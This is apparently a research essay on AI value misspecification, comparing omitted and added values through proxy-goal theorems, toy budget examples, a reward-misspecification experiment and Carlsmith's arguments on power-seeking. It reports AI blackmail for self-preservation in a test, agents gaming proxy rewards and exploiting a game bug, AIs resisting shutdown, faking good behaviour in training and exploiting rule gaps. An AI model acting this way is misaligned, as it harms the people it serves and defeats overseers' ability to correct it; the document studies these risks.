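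These results show that training on reasons and principles carries over to new situations better than training on examples of the right action. They are weaker evidence about which kind of error the training repaired. The model's written reasoning is one sign that the error was an omission. Before the training on advice, the model noted that blackmail was ethically doubtful but went ahead to protect its goal. Afterwards, it still listed blackmail as an option and mentioned the goal, but gave much more weight to privacy, honesty and the company's right to decide. That looks like a neglected concern gaining weight while the old one stays in place. But written reasoning may not reflect what goes on inside the network, and a weaker drive for self-preservation could have produced the same text.

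Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the unwanted script can remain after safety training. Its better conduct was therefore tied partly to the Claude character, and it kept the tendencies it had learned for other AIs. The stories may have worked by changing this script, which would be closer to correcting a tendency the model already had than to adding one it lacked.

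Knowing exactly what the examples contained doesn't settle the matter either, because the same examples can instil different concerns in different networks. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents had described.

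To find out which error training has corrected, researchers would have to compare the network before and after. If the old drive is as active as before but a strengthened concern outweighs it, the training supplied a missing value. The training removed an extra value if the old drive is no longer active. Such investigations may become more common. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole models down into components and now puts more effort into tracing the causes of particular misbehaviour.

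In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made neuron-by-neuron comparisons for several fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already acquired. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If training in values works the same way, an unwanted drive could stop affecting behaviour because a new mechanism suppresses it. Switching off that mechanism would test this, because the old behaviour would return if the drive were still there.

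## Whether either kind of error does more damage

If engineers could reliably tell an added value from a missing one, they would want to know which to look for first. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a mind that lacks boredom suggests that a single missing value can make an outcome worthless, and the best-known theorems about incomplete goals seem to support this.

### Goods that compete for resources

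*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who gives a goal to a robot that can reshape the world. The person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute uses limited resources and has a minimum level. The person can describe only some of the attributes. The robot pursues a proxy goal that rises with each of these and ignores the rest, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

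One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is very hard to measure, so they might tell the system only about revenue and engagement. In a simulation, the total value across all four rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting level, whichever two the system is told about.

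According to the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that is in the proxy, and get a higher score.

The floor may be tolerable, so this isn't always a disaster. The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited damage. For any level of utility u, there is a set of states that the person rates at u or better and that the resources would allow if there were no floors. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, which here means that it includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If so, pursuing any proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or lower, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition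 fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could pursue to the limit while utility kept returning to some fixed level.

An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed 0, and the proxy includes only x. The robot lowers y to its floor, −b, and raises x to b. If the person's utility is x + y, it stays at 0 however low the floor is. The condition fails here, because the states with x + y between u and 0 form an endless diagonal strip. Suppose instead that each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, so that utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The robot then leaves the person with a utility of −2 if the floor is 0, about −3.1 if it is −1, and about −148 if it is −5.

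Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that diminishing returns of this kind are enough in general. They assume that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the cost of each further unit of an attribute stays above some positive minimum. They also assume that as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources never rises and shrinks towards zero.

### A list built into the assumptions

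These theorems don't show that omissions are worse than additions, because the model doesn't include additions. An attribute is by definition something the person wants more of, so the model can't represent an AI that likes something that people are indifferent to.

Each attribute on the list must also have a floor that doesn't depend on the others. Suppose an AI can produce real wellbeing W and faked wellbeing F separately, and neither can be negative. Their total T can't fall below F, so T's floor depends on F, and the list of T and F doesn't qualify. The trick list of W − F/2 and F/2 doesn't qualify either. Of all the lists made by adding and subtracting multiples of W and F, only the list of W and F themselves, on whatever scale, has separate floors. If we drop the rule that people must want everything on the list, the AI that values T has an added value.

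This new reason to prefer one list depends on what an AI can bring about rather than on how people talk, and what an AI can bring about may change. Suppose people can hide their wellbeing as well as fake it, so that F can be negative, and the only limits are that neither W nor T can fall below zero. The list with separate floors is then W and T, and on that list the same AI has one added value and one omitted value.

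### Two AIs with the same resources

To compare the two kinds of error, we can keep the four attributes of the recommendation example and add a fifth that people don't care about. Human utility is the sum of the first four. No attribute can go below 0, and the squares of all five can add up to at most 100, so each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. The best outcome for people is 5 of each of the first four and none of the fifth, which uses the full 100 (4 × 25) and gives a utility of 20.

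AI 1 values the first two attributes equally and ignores the rest. It spends 50 on each, so each reaches √50, or about 7.07, and the human total is 14.1. On this list, AI 1 omits two values.

AI 2 has one added value. It gives each of the four attributes a weight of 1, as people do, but gives the useless fifth a weight of 2. Under this budget, the best mix is proportional to the weights, so if each of the four is x, the fifth is 2x, and 4x² + (2x)² = 100. Then x is about 3.54, and the human total is again 14.1.

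The totals match because both AIs' weights point in directions equally far from the human one. If h is the list of human weights and a is the AI's, the AI achieves

(a·h) / (|a| × |h|)

of the best possible total, where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This fraction is the cosine of the angle between a and h, which is 45 degrees for both AIs. It doesn't matter which weights are zero. An AI that ignored only one attribute would achieve 17.3, and one that ignored three would achieve 10. If AI 2 gave the fifth attribute a weight of 1, the total would be 17.9, and with a weight of 10 it would be 3.9.

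Now suppose that people need all four attributes, so that their utility is the smallest of the four. This is closer to the boredom example, in which other goods can't make up for a lack of variety. The best possible score is 5. AI 1 leaves two attributes at 0 and scores 0, while AI 2 scores 3.5.

In the last case, the limit applies to the sum of the five attributes instead of the sum of their squares, and that sum can be at most 20. Every unit counts equally toward the limit, so an AI puts all 20 units into the attribute or attributes with the largest weight. AI 1 divides them between its two attributes, and the human total is 20, the best possible. AI 2 puts them all into the fifth attribute, and the human total is 0. In both cases the smallest of the four attributes humans value is 0, although an even split among the four would have made it 5.

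| Budget | Human utility | AI 1 (omits two) | AI 2 (adds one) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to 100 | total | 14.1 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Squares add up to 100 | smallest | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Plain sum of 20 | total | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Plain sum of 20 | smallest | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Of the four cases, a missing value does more damage in one, an extra value does more in another, and the two do equal damage in the remaining two. The amount of damage depends on whether each further unit of a good takes more resources to produce, whether one good can replace another, and how strongly the AI favours the wrong things. It doesn't depend on which list of features we use, as long as we rewrite the budget in terms of that list.

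The damage is also abrupt with the plain budget. If AI 2 gave the fifth attribute a weight of 0.99, it would spend nothing on that attribute and people would get the full 20, but at 1.01 they would get nothing. With the squares, the same change lowers the total only from 17.92 to 17.85.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of abruptness in a footnote to *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on their book's website. They cite a theorem that a weighted sum over a region with flat sides is greatest at a corner, and add that many real problems are similar. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that a system whose goal depends on only some variables will often push the others to extremes. Carlsmith finds such remarks too vague to establish that value is fragile. The squares also show that the result depends on the shape of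 the budget.

The kind of error does affect whether one remedy works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot should keep every attribute missing from its goal at its starting level. Suppose the squares have to add up to 100 and the four attributes start at 1, 7, 5 and 5, for a total of 18. Under this rule, AI 1 can only trade the first attribute against the second, so it moves both to 5 and raises the total to 20. AI 2's goal includes all five attributes, so the rule doesn't restrict it, and the total falls from 18 to 14.1.

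The remedy is hard to apply even to omissions, because the robot has to protect many things that nobody has listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine it with regular changes to the goal. At each step, the person names the attribute for which extra resources would do the most good and the one for which they would do the least, and the robot adjusts only those two. They prove that, under further assumptions such as diminishing returns, this process leads to the best possible state. In the example, one step is enough because the person names the attributes that start at 1 and 7. The method also requires that the robot not prevent the person from changing its goal.

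### Nine faulty rewards from 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment comparing several kinds of faulty goal in trained agents. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, then trained agents with networks of very different sizes to see whether more capable agents scored worse on the true reward.

Besides misweightings, the proxies include ontological errors, which use different criteria to capture the same concept, and scope errors, which apply the right criteria to too small an area or too short a time.

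| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near a merge | scope | yes | yes |
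| Pandemic rules | Gives health costs too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| *River Raid* (Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| *River Raid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin doses | Uses health risk instead of cost | ontological | yes | no |

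The proxy that ignores political cost comes closest to a pure omission. The agent decided how strict social distancing should be, and its reward covered public health and the economy. Agents with larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But strict rules are unpopular when few people seem to be ill, so the true reward, which includes political cost, fell.

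The shooting penalty is the closest example to an extra value. Agents with larger networks shot less, flew better and survived longer. They earned points for passing checkpoints, so the true score didn't fall.

Pan and colleagues classify both proxies in this pair as ontological errors, so their categories don't separate omissions from additions, even though the pair might suggest that omissions are worse. The proxy that penalized shooting also rewarded survival instead of points, so it didn't only add a value. It also did harm in some cases, when agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level and earned a high proxy reward without progressing through the game.

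The labels on other rows depend on which features are listed. The true reward for the insulin task was the patient's expected cost, based on $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. The proxy replaces one value with another if the list contains risk and cost, but it only omits insulin if the list contains emergency visits and insulin. The scope error in the traffic task also becomes an omission if each stretch of road has its own entry.

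Nine cases are also too few to show a pattern. Three of the four ontological proxies failed, compared with one of the four misweighted ones. If those four failures had fallen at random among the eight proxies, the ontological group would have had at least three of them about 24% of the time. The proxies also differ in task, not just in type of error. The results depend, too, on how the researchers made the agents more capable. In *River Raid*, a movement proxy was harmless when they varied network size, but longer training lowered the true reward for what appears to be the same proxy.

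The experiment is better evidence that greater capability can make a faulty goal more harmful. When the traffic reward was average speed, small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute. Agents exploited most of the proxies even though they were strongly correlated with the true reward, so a high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe.

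Some later research, including work by Gao and colleagues, has studied what happens as agents optimize a proxy more strongly.

### Measuring an error without classifying it

The simplest alternative to classifying an error is to measure how far the proxy can be from true utility. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any outcome the AI could bring about. Let x be the outcome with the highest proxy score P and y the outcome with the highest true utility U. Then

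U(x) ≥ P(x) − ε ≥ P(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because x has the highest proxy score. An AI that maximizes the proxy therefore leaves people at most 2ε worse off, whichever kind of error it has.

Suppose AI 2 gave its useless fifth attribute a weight of only 0.1. The squares of the attributes add up to 100, so that attribute can't exceed 10. The proxy is therefore never wrong by more than 1, and people lose at most 2. They actually lose about 0.025. The same guarantee applies to an AI that misweights the fourth attribute by giving it 0.9 instead of 1.

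This measure doesn't depend on the list of features, unlike a difference between weights. For example, the gap in utility between T and W is F on any list.

The bound is a guarantee rather than an estimate, and it is useless for large errors. For the original AI 1 and AI 2, it allows losses of about 28 and 40, although people had only 20 to lose. It also requires the proxy to be close on every outcome the AI can reach, not only those that came up in training.

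Yudkowsky now predicts, in a comment that Carlsmith quotes, that an AI will get parts of the utility function roughly right in training, but that what maximizes those parts outside training will be far from what people hoped.

A second measure is how much information the proxy contains about people's true values. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure this in bits. If a designer conveys preferences in a message of k bits, the proxy can contain at most k bits of information about them, whether the message consists of ratings, computer code or written principles.

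They ask how much information a proxy needs to be safe when an extremely capable AI maximizes it. In their model, good outcomes are rare, and nobody knows in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. The proxy therefore has to identify many good outcomes, so that at least one is likely to be attainable. If each outcome is attainable with probability p, about 1/p of them are needed. Their theorem gives the minimum as

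bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here p is the chance of attaining the easiest outcome, and v is the lowest acceptable average reward. The quantity q is the average true reward from maximizing the best goal chosen without any knowledge of people's preferences, plus half its standard deviation. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3. If p is also one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

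Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a capable coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures illustrate the theorem and are not measurements. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Training, however, relies on generalizing from some outcomes to others like them. An extended version of the theorem lets a group of similar outcomes share a reward, but still treats different groups as independent.

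The measure doesn't depend on whether the proxy leaves something out or mixes in something irrelevant. But a proxy with plenty of information can still be dangerous. For example, −W reverses human value while containing all the information in W, because changing the sign recovers W. Finding too little information can therefore show that a proxy is unsafe under the theorem's assumptions, but the measure can't show that a proxy is safe.

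Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too hard. They restrain the AI by penalizing it for departing from the ways of acting that are best when it has no information. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy within that limit and some strength of penalty let the AI do better on average than it could with no information. The proof assumes that those default ways of acting sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Developers similarly restrain a language model when they keep it close to its original version during later training, or stop the training early.

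### Whether the AI turns down dangerous options

These theorems are about goals for outcomes. In November 2025, Carlsmith argued that safety should rest mainly on motives about actions, such as an aversion to lying. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it optimized for them extremely hard. But he argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and turns down any chance to seize power or resist shutdown, not one they would trust with the whole future.

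In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI takes a chance to seize power depends on four things: how content it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the methods involved, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. An extra ambition or a missing aversion could therefore lead it to try. Many other errors would make no difference. An AI without boredom, for example, couldn't fill the future with repetition if it stopped when people told it to.

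Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind can tolerate more error than long-term goals can. He compares recognizing a cat with producing the most catlike image possible. An image classifier can be reliable in practice even though it can be fooled by doctored pictures that would never fool a person. Producing the most catlike image requires a much more accurate concept, because the search favors whatever scores highest, including images that score highly only because the concept is wrong. A ban on lying is more like recognition. The AI has to check whether an action is a lie and, if so, choose another, but it doesn't have to find the most honest action possible.

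People's concepts also differ without causing disaster. Bob and Sally might disagree about what honesty requires in some far-fetched case. That disagreement alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where we trust Sally to be honest.

A simple rule can limit the harm either AI does, even if its goals stay as wrong as before. Suppose neither AI may let any of the four human attributes fall below 4. The smallest attribute is then 4 for both AIs under both budgets. If the minimum is mistakenly set at 3.9, the smallest attribute is 3.9, so a small error in the rule does only a little harm. The rule restricts outcomes, so it is only a rough model of a ban on certain actions, but it works as a filter in the same way.

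The example also shows how such rules fail. If the rule leaves out the fourth attribute, both AIs reduce that attribute to 0 under the plain budget. Carlsmith discusses a similar problem, in which an AI barred from one harmful route to its goal finds the nearest route that the rules don't cover. He considers this one of the two biggest difficulties for his approach. The other is how much weight to give the rules. The AI will break them when enough is at stake if they have too little weight, and it may become too cautious to be useful if they have too much.

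Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's good behaviour in ordinary situations is reassuring. They argue that almost every choice is extreme for a superintelligence, because it has options that no human or AI has had before. A superintelligence that is strange only in extreme cases would then be strange most of the time. This argument is on the same page as the footnote about corners that Carlsmith's essay quotes.

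Carlsmith replies that the change doesn't have to be so large. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. He also points out that strange behaviour isn't necessarily a grab for power. He finds the arguments for the fragility of long-term goals underdeveloped, and he knows of no similar argument that slightly wrong standards for following instructions lead to catastrophe.

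That is a gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but the comparison with image recognition has a gap too. An AI with a difficult long-term task has a reason to search for gaps in its rules, because the rules make the task harder, whereas a classifier has no reason to search for pictures that it will misjudge. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that such an AI would naturally treat an order to stop as an obstacle. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI would not by default let its developers change its goals. If they are right, regularly updating a robot's goal fails as a remedy too.

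Carlsmith concedes much of this. He leaves out of his comparison AIs that only pretend to behave well in training, a possibility that worries him a great deal. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability with few dangerous options. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power when their motives are strange.

In an interview with Wilbin, Max Harms argues that obedience is unstable when it is only a limit on an AI's other goals, such as making the world good, because those goals give the AI reasons to resist shutdown. He suggests removing this conflict, rather than managing it, by making obedience the AI's only goal. Compared with the usual list of human values, such an AI would have one extra value and lack a great many others, and Harms thinks it would be safer without them. According to the October 2025 interview, essentially nobody had yet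 tested the idea in practice.
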